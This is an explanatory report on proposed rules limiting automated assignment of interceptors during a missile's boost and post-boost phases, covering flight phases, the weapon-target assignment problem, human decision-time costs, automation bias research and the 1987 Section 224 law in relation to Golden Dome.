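# Limits on Automated Target Assignment in Missile Defence

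## Phases of missile flight and the decisions a defence makes

Ballistic missile defence is the attempt to destroy a missile or its warheads in flight, usually by steering an interceptor rocket into their path. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents, so software already does much of the work of finding it, tracking it and choosing an interceptor. A phase limit is a proposed kind of arms control rule that would bar automated systems from assigning interceptors to an incoming missile before it reaches a set phase of its flight. The closest existing rule is Section 224 of a 1987 US law, which requires a person to make an affirmative decision before American defences fire at a missile in the early phases of its flight.

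The subject has mattered more since January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered the programme now called Golden Dome. It would be a layered defence of the United States against missiles from any adversary, partly using interceptors that would wait in orbit and hit missiles while their motors burn. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon plans to connect existing defences by 2028 and add newer technology by 2035, and flight tests of the orbiting interceptors begin in 2027. The general in charge puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that could broadly meet the order's requirements.

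### One missile from launch to impact

*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an American Physical Society study of whether the United States could stop a North Korean attack, gives figures for a Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuelled intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), flying from North Korea to Boston. The missile would cover about 11,000 km in about 40 minutes.

The missile's rocket motors burn for the first 289 seconds. This is the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes in most current ICBMs. Solid-fuel missiles burn out sooner, and North Korea's newer Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds. By burnout an ICBM has left the atmosphere and is typically moving at 6 to 7 km a second, according to *Alternatives for Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, a Congressional Budget Office study (Arthur and Samanta Roy, 2004).

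In the post-boost phase the missile releases its payload. On a missile with several warheads, a small manoeuvring stage called the bus adjusts its course before releasing each warhead, so that each can fall on a different target. The bus also releases decoys. The phase would last about 500 seconds for a missile built like the American MX Peacekeeper of the 1980s, but may be very short for one with a single warhead.

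Specialists classify the time between burnout and warhead release differently. The American Physical Society has no separate post-boost phase and counts warhead release as part of midcourse. Arthur and Samanta Roy mention the name "ascent phase" for this period. Williams and Dahlgren (2022), in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, use the term "early intercept" and close that window 100 seconds after burnout. A missile that is still releasing warheads can therefore be in midcourse under one definition and in the post-boost phase under another, which complicates any rule that depends on the phase.

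The midcourse phase is the unpowered flight through space, which takes 20 to 30 minutes on a path from North Korea to the continental United States. The terminal phase begins when the warhead reenters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 km, and it lasts less than a minute.

### What the defence knows in each phase

A missile is easy to find during boost because its exhaust plume is hot and bright, and infrared sensors on satellites detect it within a minute of launch. For a Hwasong-15, the American Physical Society assumes that the defence detects the missile about 45 seconds after launch and needs another 20 seconds to get a trajectory good enough to fire on. Everything the missile carries is still together at this stage, so a single hit can stop all of it.

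A ballistic missile's destination is hard to establish during the burn because it depends on the missile's speed and direction at burnout, and both keep changing until then. On a path of 10,000 km the burn ends at about 7 km a second, and at that point one extra metre per second carries the warhead about 6 km further. A final stage that accelerates at three times the pull of gravity therefore moves its landing point by some 180 km with every second it burns. In the American Physical Society's model of a Hwasong-15 on its way to Los Angeles, an intercept before 260 seconds keeps the warhead from reaching even the Aleutian Islands, but by 285 seconds Los Angeles is in range. The missile can also turn in what engineers call a dog-leg manoeuvre. For example, it might set off toward the north-eastern United States and then veer toward Alaska.

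A defence can fire an interceptor before anyone can tell where the missile is going, and possibly before anyone is sure what it is. The interceptor's software only has to predict where the missile will be two or three minutes later, and a rough trajectory is enough for that. A few more seconds would help the crew check whether the sensors have found an ICBM, another type of missile or a spoof. A mistake could be very serious, because many intercepts of North Korean missiles would have to take place over China, and interceptor stages and any kill vehicles that missed would come down in China or Russia.

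Burnout mostly determines where a missile will land. The missile then coasts, and Arthur and Samanta Roy compare its path to that of a basketball after it leaves the player's fingertips. Sensors can predict the impact point from the missile's position and speed. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, a brief in favour of the programme, says that today's American satellites can warn of a launch and predict the point of impact, though their tracks are too coarse to guide an interceptor. However, a bus that is still making corrections has not yet given its remaining warheads their final paths, and some warheads can steer after release. North Korea has tested manoeuvring and gliding warheads on shorter-range missiles, but so far not on an ICBM.

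The warhead's path is now predictable, but the defence no longer has a single target. The warhead travels with the spent final stage, bits of insulation, and any decoys the attacker added, a group called a threat cloud. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a metallised balloon keeps pace with a nuclear warhead. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon and release empty balloons beside it, so that they all look alike.

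According to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, a single missile launched by accident would carry five to ten warheads, and one Russian submarine would carry about 100 warheads on 16 missiles. The submarine's 16 missiles would be 16 targets during boost and about 100 a few minutes later, not counting decoys. The only system now deployed to defend the continental United States against ICBMs, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. The American Physical Society expects its crews to fire four or five at each object that they cannot rule out as a warhead. At four per object, one warhead and ten convincing balloons would use up all 44.

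During re-entry, air drag strips away the light decoys, which makes the warhead easier to identify, but only in the last ten seconds or so before it explodes. An interceptor launched that late must be based close to the place it protects, so a terminal defence can cover a city or a command post but not a country.

### The seven steps of an engagement

Whatever the phase, a defence goes through the same steps in roughly the same order. Existing systems automate them to very different degrees.

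| Step | What it settles | Automation in existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Has something launched? | Automated: infrared satellites and forward radars raise the alarm |
| Track | Where is it, and where will it be? | Automated: early data cue larger radars |
| Identify as hostile | Is this an attack, and which object is the warhead? | Partly automated: software sorts the objects, people judge the launch |
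| Assign an interceptor | Which interceptor goes to which missile or warhead? | Largely automated: software works out the pairings for the crew |
| Release weapons | May the interceptor fire? | A person decides in GMD; Patriot and Aegis also have automatic modes |
| Guide | How does the interceptor reach its target? | Automated, above all in the last seconds |
| Assess the result | Did the hit destroy the right object? | Partly automated and unreliable |

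Patriot is the US Army's shorter-range air and missile defence system, and Aegis is the Navy's ship-based one. The steps in the early rows of the table are coming to need fewer people. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that the armed forces have updated some older sensors to follow several types of threat at once and need fewer staff.

In a boost-phase engagement, the first five steps merge into what Arthur and Samanta Roy call the commit stage, the time between the missile's launch and the interceptor's. They call everything after it the flyout stage. Every second a person spends on identification or release leaves the interceptor one second less to fly. The next section quantifies this trade-off.

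Target assignment pairs an interceptor with a missile or warhead. Weapons release is the permission to fire, which a commander may give for one target, a group of targets or a period. If the permission covers a period, software can go on making pairings that the commander no longer reviews individually, and those pairings determine what the interceptors hit. Section 224 covers the decision to fire, while a phase limit would apply one step earlier, to the pairing.

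A second choice of target happens during guidance, with no person involved. GMD's fire control centres send the interceptor toward a predicted point in space, where it releases a kill vehicle, a device about 1.4 metres long that destroys the warhead by colliding with it. The kill vehicle's infrared sensors detect the objects in the cloud only about a minute before the collision and cannot resolve them until the last few seconds. Its onboard computer compares them with stored information on how the warhead should look, along with any data from the ground, and steers toward the best match. A ban on all automated choice of target in midcourse would therefore ban the kill vehicle itself. Boost-phase interceptors would also need computers for homing, to find the missile's dim body next to its bright plume, so a workable limit on automation by phase has to distinguish assigning an interceptor from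 homing one already in flight.

Assessing whether an intercept destroyed the warhead is the weakest step in the defence. The United States has put 22 sets of infrared detectors on commercial satellites to register the flash of a collision. They might be able to tell whether an interceptor destroyed a heavy warhead or a light balloon, but it is less clear that they could tell a warhead from a piece of the booster. Without a reliable assessment, a crew cannot fire once, check the result, and fire again only if the first shot failed. GMD has never been tested in that mode.

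### Forms of human control

Three terms describe how people stand in relation to these steps.

*Human in the loop* means that a person must approve an engagement before it happens. In GMD, for example, software prepares the engagement, but no interceptor leaves its silo until the crew has authority to launch it.

*Human on the loop* means that the system engages by itself but a person can stop it. In Patriot's automatic mode, for example, the battery fires at whatever meets its criteria for a threat unless an operator intervenes. Against a fast missile, the operator may have only seconds to do so.

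*Pre-delegation* means giving a person or a machine authority in advance to fire under stated conditions. In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave American commanders this authority for nuclear weapons in air defence, so that they would not have to contact him while bombers were approaching.

These arrangements overlap in practice. An operator who switches Patriot to automatic has pre-delegated the firing to a machine and stays on the loop. The American Physical Society's calculations for boost-phase defence often assume that interceptors fire "almost automatically", with no time for a decision once a trajectory is available. Any human decision would then come before the launch, perhaps hours before, when someone puts the system on alert. Whether such a decision satisfies a rule like Section 224 is a legal question discussed later.

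### Why the end of the post-boost phase is the natural line

The most natural phase limit would bar automated systems from assigning an interceptor to a missile until the missile's post-boost phase has ended. By about then, the bus has made its last correction, so unless the warheads can steer, their paths are fixed and the defence can work out where each will fall. The number of objects has also stopped growing. Most of the flight is still to come, so a person has minutes to look at the evidence, compared with seconds during boost. The limit would also follow a line already drawn in American law, since Section 224 covers the boost and post-boost phases.

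A ban on automated target assignment until a missile has released its warhead and decoys would also leave most present-day defences unaffected. In a GMD engagement, interceptors launch only after the missile has released these objects and long-range radars have tracked them. Aegis interceptors attack ICBM warheads later in midcourse, and Patriot and the Army's THAAD system work at or near the end of a missile's flight. The ban would chiefly restrict boost-phase weapons, mainly the space-based interceptors in Golden Dome. These are designed to hit the missile while it is still one object, and the ban would remove that advantage unless people could assign targets fast enough.

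The line is also hard to apply in practice, because the end of warhead release is much harder to observe than burnout, when the plume goes out. Release may end almost immediately after burnout on a simple missile, or eight minutes or more later on one like the MX. A defence that waits for the bus to finish has to judge from radar returns, while the number of objects is growing, that no more will be released.

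## How interceptors are assigned and how much time a person has

Since the 1950s, operations researchers have studied how to divide a limited stock of weapons among a set of targets, which they call the weapon-target assignment problem. A phase limit would bar software from doing this calculation early in a missile's flight. How much this would hamper the defence depends on how hard the calculation is and how many seconds a person needs to do or check it.

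### The problem and a small example

Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the standard form of the problem. For a defence that counts each interceptor separately, the aim is to choose the values of x that minimise

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here j numbers the incoming missiles and i numbers the interceptors. Vⱼ is the value of missile j, which in defence means the harm it would do if it got through. pᵢⱼ is the kill probability, the chance that interceptor i destroys missile j. The decision variable xᵢⱼ equals 1 if interceptor i goes to missile j and 0 if it does not. Each interceptor can go to at most one missile, so for every i the values of xᵢⱼ over all j add up to 0 or 1.

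The term 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that missile j survives interceptor i. The product (Π) of these chances over all the interceptors assigned to a missile is the chance that it survives them all. The expected loss is the sum (Σ) of value times survival chance over all the missiles.

Suppose two incoming missiles would cause losses of 10 and 6 if they got through, and the defence has three interceptors that each hit with probability 0.7. A missile survives one interceptor with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The best choice is to send two interceptors at the first missile and one at the second, which gives an expected loss of 10 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.7. The reverse split gives 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.09 = 3.54. Sending all three at the first missile lets the second through and gives 10 × 0.027 + 6 = 6.27.

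A person can check this example by hand, but the number of possible assignments grows very fast. Each interceptor can go to any of n missiles or stay in reserve, so m interceptors allow (n + 1)^m assignments. That gives 27 assignments in the example, about 26 billion for ten interceptors against ten missiles, and about 2.8 × 10²⁶ for twenty against twenty. A computer checking a billion assignments a second would take 26 seconds for the ten-by-ten case and about nine billion years for the twenty-by-twenty case. Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case in a time that grows only moderately with its size.

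The problem is easy when all the interceptors are alike. The defence can then assign them one at a time, each to the missile where it reduces the expected loss most. In the example, the first interceptor would reduce the loss by 7 at the missile worth 10 and by 4.2 at the missile worth 6, so it goes to the missile worth 10. A second interceptor there would reduce the loss by only 2.1, so the next one goes to the missile worth 6. The last one would reduce the loss by 2.1 at the missile worth 10 and by 1.26 at the other, so it goes to the missile worth 10. This "greedy" rule gives an expected loss of 2.7, the lowest possible.

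Interceptors in orbit are at different distances from each missile, and many cannot reach a given missile at all. The greedy rule can then go wrong. Suppose there are only two interceptors for the same two missiles. Interceptor A can hit either missile with probability 0.7, while B can reach only the missile worth 10 and hits it with probability 0.6. Under the greedy rule, A goes to the missile worth 10 because that is the largest single gain, and B has to go there too. The other missile gets through, and the expected loss is 7.2. Sending B to the missile worth 10 and A to the other lowers the expected loss to 5.8. A hurried person would probably make the same mistake, and would find it harder to notice with hundreds of interceptors on the screen.

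### How software solves it

Exact methods find the best assignment without checking every one. Most use a technique called branch and bound. The program divides the possible assignments into groups and calculates a lower limit on the loss for each group. If it has already found an assignment with a loss below that limit, it discards the whole group.

The speed depends on how good these bounds are. In one of their methods, Ahuja and colleagues take logarithms, which turns the product in the formula into a sum. They then replace each curve with straight lines that lie just below it, so that standard optimisation software can handle the problem. When they wrote, no exact method could solve even 20 weapons against 20 targets. Their methods solved cases of up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly, and found nearly optimal answers for 200 of each within a few seconds.

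*Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) describes a program that starts with a limited set of candidate pairings and adds others only when they might reduce the loss. It handles problems with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop, and it finds exact solutions in seconds to problems that previously took hours. Even a large missile attack would be small by comparison, so computing the assignment for a fixed list of missiles and interceptors no longer limits a defence.

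Heuristics such as the greedy rule do not guarantee the best answer, but they are faster, simpler or need less communication. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adapts the greedy rule to a network of weapon platforms with no central computer. Each platform knows only its own weapons and the targets it can see. It bids for a target according to how much its weapon would reduce the expected loss, and the platforms pass the bids to their neighbours until they all agree. The network can accept many bids at once because bids for different targets do not interfere. This reduces radio traffic that an enemy might detect.

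A design like this would suit a large constellation of satellites, but it would complicate a phase limit. Many platforms work out the assignment by exchanging information, and none has complete information during the exchange. A person who has to approve the assignment can do so only after the network has settled it and sent it to the ground.

Learned solvers use a neural network trained in advance so that they can answer quickly. *Fast Assignment in Asset-Guarding Engagements using Function Approximation* (2024) uses one to estimate whether a pursuer can catch a target and how soon, which is the slow part of setting up the problem. Conventional software then makes the assignment. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) applies a large language model to the version of the problem in which the situation changes during the fight.

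A trained network's speed advantage can be smaller than it looks. In *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (2026), which concerns teams of cooperating machines rather than missile defence, a trained network still worked on problems too large for exact optimisation to solve within an hour. The network ran in less than a millisecond, but preparing its inputs took 99.87% of the total decision time. Missile defence software would probably face a similar problem, because it must first work out which interceptors can reach which missiles from tracks that are still changing.

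All of this concerns a single round of shots. In the dynamic version of the problem, the defence fires, looks at the result and then assigns the interceptors it has left. If each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying a missile, two will destroy it 91% of the time, whether the defence fires them together or one after the other. But if the defence fires the second only after seeing the first miss, it uses 1.3 interceptors on average instead of 2. This saving depends on assessing hits, which is the weakest step in today's defences, and on having time for a second interceptor to reach the missile, which the defence does not have while the missile is still boosting.

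### Where software does better than a person, and how it fails

Software has the clearest advantage when there are many missiles, the interceptors can reach different ones, and the best assignment changes within seconds. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes space-based defence this way. An interceptor in orbit gets one shot, and only while a missile is burning within its range. In a large attack, several interceptors could reach each of hundreds of missiles, and the system would have seconds to decide which missiles to attack and which to leave to later layers. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who both support Golden Dome, conclude that no person could decide on each shot.

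The best public comparisons of people and software come from DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments that test AI tools for battle management. In DASH-2, staff matching aircraft and weapons to a set of targets produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, though not all of the AI plans would have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Department of War rated the software about as accurate as the human teams. It said that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

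Software had a larger advantage in DASH-3, in September 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and 48% of the plans were valid. For the best AI tool, 97% were valid. The software needed less than a minute, according to the Air Force's own account, published by Nellis Air Force Base.

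The comparison favours the machines in some ways. The organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and chose problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the briefing data beforehand, and the 97% score came from one tool among six companies' entries. The reported tasks, such as planning an airstrike and rerouting aircraft, were more complicated than pairing interceptors with missiles but allowed far more time. The experiments are good evidence that software can sort through options faster than a staff can, but they do not measure how long a trained crew would need to approve a pairing that software had already made.

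Software adds little to target assignment when there is only one missile. If North Korea fired a single ICBM with no decoys at the United States, the only assignment decision for the GMD system would be how many of its similar interceptors to fire. The hard part would be finding out whether the launch was real and where the missile was going.

The formula takes the values and kill probabilities as given, so if they are wrong, even a perfect solver gives a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

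Kill probabilities are hard to know. GMD interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, or 55% of the time. If each interceptor succeeded or failed independently, four of them would stop a warhead about 96% of the time. The formula assumes this independence when it multiplies the warhead's chances of surviving each interceptor. But the American Physical Society warns that extra interceptors do not help when they all fail for the same reason, such as a design flaw or a failure to tell the warhead from other objects. If all four always hit or missed together, the chance of stopping the warhead would stay at 55%. GMD has fired a salvo only once, using two interceptors, so the test record is not enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth. The estimated hit rate for a single interceptor may also be too high. The tests are scripted, only two have used a mock warhead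 on a missile of ICBM range, and the simulations that fill the gaps routinely rely on optimistic models of performance.

Decoys corrupt the other input, each missile's value. In the worked example, if the software mistakes the missile worth 10 for a decoy and gives it a value of zero, it sends all three interceptors at the missile worth 6. The real expected loss is then 10.16 instead of 2.7, but the software reports 0.16. The same error can happen during boost, since the American Physical Society lists decoy rockets launched with the real missile among the likely countermeasures. It also lists firing several ICBMs at almost the same time. No GMD test has included more than one attacking missile, so nobody has seen how well the system assigns interceptors in such an attack.

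A person cannot calculate assignments better than a good solver, but can question its inputs. For example, they may know that a neighbouring country announced a satellite launch that morning, or that a sensor gave false alarms the week before. The main drawback of human control in boost-phase defence is the time these checks take.

### A time budget for the boost phase

In an illustrative case with round numbers, a missile burns for 180 seconds. The defence needs 45 seconds to detect it and track it well enough to fire, which leaves 135 seconds to decide and to fly the interceptor out. If a person takes 30 seconds to decide, the interceptor has 105 seconds to fly.

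An interceptor's reach is roughly its speed multiplied by its flight time. At 4 km a second, 135 seconds gives 540 km and 105 seconds gives 420 km. The area that one interceptor can cover grows with the square of its reach, so the constellation must grow by (135/105)², or about 1.65 times, to cover the same area. The same calculation for other delays gives the following:

| Time for a person to decide | Time left for the interceptor | Interceptors needed, compared with no decision time |
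|---|---|---|
| None | 135 seconds | 1.0 |
| 10 seconds | 125 seconds | 1.2 |
| 30 seconds | 105 seconds | 1.7 |
| 60 seconds | 75 seconds | 3.2 |
| 90 seconds | 45 seconds | 9.0 |

The first ten seconds are fairly cheap, and each further ten cost more than the last.

The American Physical Society's study provides a check on this rule because it calculates constellations with and without a 30-second decision. It considers a salvo of ten North Korean missiles, either the Hwasong-15 or the faster-burning Hwasong-18. For the Hwasong-15, it assumes that interceptors can leave 65 seconds after the missiles launch and must arrive by 285 seconds, which gives them 220 seconds of flight. For the Hwasong-18, they can leave at 45 seconds and must arrive by 165, which gives them 120 seconds.

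| Attack | Interceptors with no decision time | Interceptors with 30 seconds | Increase in the study | Increase by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Hwasong-15 | 4,000 | 5,500 | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Ten Hwasong-18 | 16,000 | 36,000 | 2.25 times | 1.8 times |

The rule works well for the slow-burning missile but gives too low a figure for the fast-burning one. Much of the difference comes from the interceptor's acceleration. Under the study's assumptions, an interceptor accelerates at ten times the pull of gravity until it reaches 4 km a second. That takes about 40 seconds, during which it covers only half the distance it would at full speed, so it loses the equivalent of 20 seconds of flight. Taking 20 seconds off every flight time raises the estimate to 2.0 times for the Hwasong-18 and leaves it at 1.4 for the Hwasong-15. For the 180-second missile it gives about 1.8, a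 better figure than 1.65.

The study estimates that a constellation of 400 interceptors would cost $8 billion to $13 billion to deploy, or roughly $20 million to $33 million for each interceptor. At that rate, the extra interceptors needed for those 30 seconds would cost $30 billion to $50 billion for ten Hwasong-15s, which require 1,500 more, and $400 billion to $650 billion for ten Hwasong-18s, which require 20,000 more. These prices date from a 2012 study, and cheaper commercial rockets and satellites could lower them by a factor of ten or more, but the ratio between the two constellations would stay the same.

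Decision time also limits defences that fire from ships or drones. For a fast interceptor of 5 km a second, a 30-second decision reduces the distance from which it can reach a Hwasong-15 by about 120 km, and a Hwasong-18 by about 135 km. The study found that this leaves no safe place to put the interceptors against a Hwasong-18 launched from a northern site.

However, the 30 seconds need not all come out of the interceptor's flight time. The American Physical Society counts decision time from the moment the defence has a first estimate of the trajectory. Satellites would detect a Hwasong-18 about 15 seconds before that, so a crew that reacts to the first alarm gains 15 seconds without shortening the flight, though it has very little information at that point. Better sensors could add more time. Williams and Dahlgren model launch delays of 75, 50 and 30 seconds, and they expect advances in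 radar and infrared imaging to shorten detection and tracking. A government that gained 15 seconds this way could give the crew longer to decide or buy fewer interceptors. An attacker can also cancel the gain by building missiles that burn faster, as North Korea did when it moved from the Hwasong-15 to the Hwasong-18.

### Midcourse and terminal defence

A person has much more time to decide once the missile has stopped burning. For example, if a warhead coasts for 25 minutes (1,500 seconds), tracking and sorting the objects takes 300 seconds, and an interceptor takes 600 seconds to fly out, 600 seconds remain. A 30-second decision uses one twentieth of that. If the crew fires again only after seeing the first interceptor miss, and the second flight takes another 300 seconds, 300 seconds remain for assessment and both decisions. A person still has minutes, so a rule that requires human assignment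 in midcourse would do little to weaken a defence against a small attack. Against a hundred warheads with decoys, the crew would have plenty of time to approve a plan but could not realistically work one out by hand.

If a warhead's terminal phase lasts 50 seconds and it must be hit at least 10 seconds before it explodes, the defence has 40 seconds to intercept it. An interceptor that needs 20 seconds to reach the warhead leaves 20 seconds for everything else, so a 30-second decision that starts at re-entry would take too long. However, the defence has usually been tracking the warhead for many minutes by then, so a commander can approve the engagement before re-entry begins. Even with early approval, software still has to pick out the warhead in the last seconds.

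### Approving a shot, a salvo or a mode

A person can keep control over an engagement by approving each shot, approving a whole salvo, or approving a mode in advance. These options take very different amounts of time during the flight, and the person has different information when making each decision.

Having a person approve each shot gives the closest control but scales worst as the number of missiles grows. Suppose ten missiles launch together and one operator spends seven seconds on each pairing of interceptor and missile. The last interceptor leaves after 70 seconds. In the illustrative budget it has 65 seconds to fly, and covering that last missile as well as the first would take about 4.3 times as many interceptors as with no delay. Ten operators working in parallel would finish in seven seconds, but someone must then decide which operator handles which missile and keep two operators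 from choosing the same interceptor. In practice software would do that, so part of the assignment would still be automatic.

Approving the plan takes the same time however many missiles are in the salvo, because software proposes all the pairings and one person accepts or rejects them together. A 30-second decision then has about the effect shown in the tables. The person has no time to examine individual pairings and instead judges whether an attack is under way.

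Approval works less well when the missiles in a salvo launch at different times. The American Physical Society's salvos are spread over as much as three minutes, and in the longest of these, a Hwasong-18 launched at the start would have burned out before the last missile left the ground. The crew must either approve each new group separately or let the first approval cover missiles that nobody has seen yet, which makes it permission to fire for a period of time.

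Approving a mode in advance is a form of pre-delegation. It takes no time during the flight, but everything then depends on the criteria for firing. Gopalaswamy and Dant want the rules for the space-based layer written and rehearsed long before anyone needs them. Their model is Israel's civil defence warning system, in which a radar detection can set off an alert within seconds, under rules that thousands of real launches have tested. The comparison is useful, but it understates the difficulty of writing rules for interceptors. A false siren sends people to shelters for a few minutes, whereas a mistaken launch during the boost phase may fire weapons over China at something that is not an attack. The rules for interceptors also can't be tested on thousands of real ICBM launches.

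A fourth arrangement would keep a person on the loop, able to call off interceptors already in flight. This would recover nearly all the lost seconds but would waste interceptors on false alarms. The machine would also take the first step, and the target country might see the launch before anyone cancelled it.

### How well people judge a machine's advice

The value of a person's approval depends on whether they catch the machine's mistakes. Researchers distinguish automation bias, which is following a machine's wrong advice, from algorithm aversion, which is rejecting its correct advice.

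Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong.

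In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the public did so in 9%. Counting only the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates from the researchers' statistical model are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers told them that the source had been tested extensively, which is sensible if the description is true. A missile defence crew that hears its system has passed its tests may trust it more than the scripted GMD tests justify.

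Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust of machines, because they seem to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

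Even a modest rate of wrong refusals can raise a defence's expected loss considerably. In the worked example, suppose one person approves all three interceptors together and wrongly refuses one time in ten. A refusal lets both missiles through, for a loss of 16, so the expected loss rises from 2.7 to 4.03, which is worse than the 3.54 from assigning the interceptors badly. If the person approved each shot separately and the mistakes were independent, the expected loss would be 3.59. In practice the mistakes would probably be correlated, since a crew that doubts the attack is real will doubt every shot.

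Applying the cadets' results to missile defence is risky in other ways too. The cadets were students taking a survey, not trained operators in a crisis. They also had their own view of the aircraft and formed a judgement before any advice arrived. In the boost phase, nearly everything on the crew's screens has already passed through the software that recommends firing, so the crew has much less to check the recommendation against. Accuracy can make this worse, since an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

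A defence could copy the useful part of the experiment by showing the crew the raw sensor picture first and then the recommendation. If the crew took the ten seconds that the cadets had in the slower rounds, the illustrative constellation would need to be about a fifth larger.

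## The 1987 US rule on boost-phase defence and Golden Dome

A boost-phase defence that fires without waiting for a person needs fewer interceptors in orbit, but American law has forbidden the government to develop one since December 1987. The rule is a single sentence, Section 224 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987). It bars federal agencies from planning, paying for or supporting work on command and control systems that would let a boost-phase or post-boost defence against ballistic missiles open fire without a decision by a person at an appropriate level of authority. The United States has never fielded a boost-phase or post-boost defence against long-range missiles, so nobody has had to work out exactly what the rule requires. Golden Dome may be the first programme to make that necessary.

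### The software dispute of the 1980s

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for research into defences that could make nuclear missiles useless, and the Pentagon organised the work as the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The plans relied heavily on orbiting weapons that would hit Soviet missiles in the four or five minutes before their engines burned out. In April 1984 senators pressed Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, and the head of the Pentagon's research agency, Robert Cooper, on who would decide to fire in that time. Both conceded that a computer might have to. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision, and Keyworth said he had not.

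The best-known criticism of the software came from David Parnas, a computer scientist who advised the Navy. In 1985 he joined a panel on computing for battle management that the Pentagon's SDI office had set up, and he soon resigned. He gave his reasons that autumn in an article, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He argued that software that aims weapons depends on assumptions about the targets, and that the Soviet Union would keep the features of its warheads and decoys secret and could change them. He added that nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a war. Programmers usually get military software to work by correcting it in the field, and he argued that a battle lasting half an hour would leave no time for that.

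Parnas concluded that the country could never trust the system. He worried mainly that missiles would get through, and having a person decide when to fire would not have resolved that concern. Section 224 deals with a different failure, in which the defence fires at something that is not an attack.

The U.S. Congress passed the section as one of several limits on SDI. Neighbouring sections set the programme's budget, restricted contracts with foreign firms, barred the transfer of SDI technology to the Soviet Union and prohibited the deployment of any anti-ballistic missile system without a new law. The same act restricted tests of an antisatellite weapon until October 1988. The human decision rule therefore looks like part of a wider effort to keep SDI under congressional control, although the section does not state its purpose.

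The argument about software continued after the law passed. In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a congressional research office, published *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software*. OTA saw a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically in its first use in a war, losing 90% or more of its performance. This wording comes from *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), a reply by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported SDI. The reply also points out that "significant" meant large enough to take seriously, and that newspapers had wrongly reported it as "likely".

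OTA based its judgement on experience with other large systems. The long-distance telephone network, with about 50 million lines of code, had become dependable only after long use and many corrections. Estimates for SDI ran as high as 100 million lines, and the system would not have been used in real conditions before the war it was designed for.

The Heritage Foundation answered that the critics had assumed one enormous program on one central computer. If many small computers on satellites and at command posts shared the work, a fault in one would not bring down the rest. Its main example was Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit, each able to find and hit a missile with little guidance from the ground. It also cited a 1985 estimate by the Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, that a defence with no coordination between weapons would need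 only 20% more of them than a perfectly coordinated one.

A simple model shows when the 20% is plausible. Suppose interceptors never miss, and each picks one of 100 missiles at random. Destroying 30 missiles then takes about 36 interceptors on average, 20% more than a coordinated defence would need. Destroying 90 takes about 229, about two and a half times as many as with coordination, because most of the later interceptors choose missiles that others have already hit. Lack of coordination therefore adds few interceptors if the defence aims only to thin out an attack, but many if it aims to stop it.

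The Heritage Foundation also proposed testing the software against simulated attacks, since a computer cannot tell a simulation from a real attack. But a simulation includes only the tricks its designers thought of, and Parnas was worried about the ones they missed. Programs of 100 million lines are no longer unusual. His objection about testing has held up better, as GMD's scripted, single-missile tests show.

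Decentralised software makes human control harder, because the choice of target moves into the interceptors, where no person can review it. The Heritage Foundation's answer was to have people give the order to begin the battle, while software aimed the weapons at particular missiles and timed their release. The law had by then required a human decision for 17 months. Many of today's plans for Golden Dome raise the same question of how much that one order can cover.

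### What each phrase covers

The ban applies to every "agency of the Federal Government", so it covers the Space Force, the Missile Defense Agency and civilian bodies. A contractor is not an agency, so it does not break the rule by working on an automatic system with its own money, but a federal agency that paid for that work would be breaking the law.

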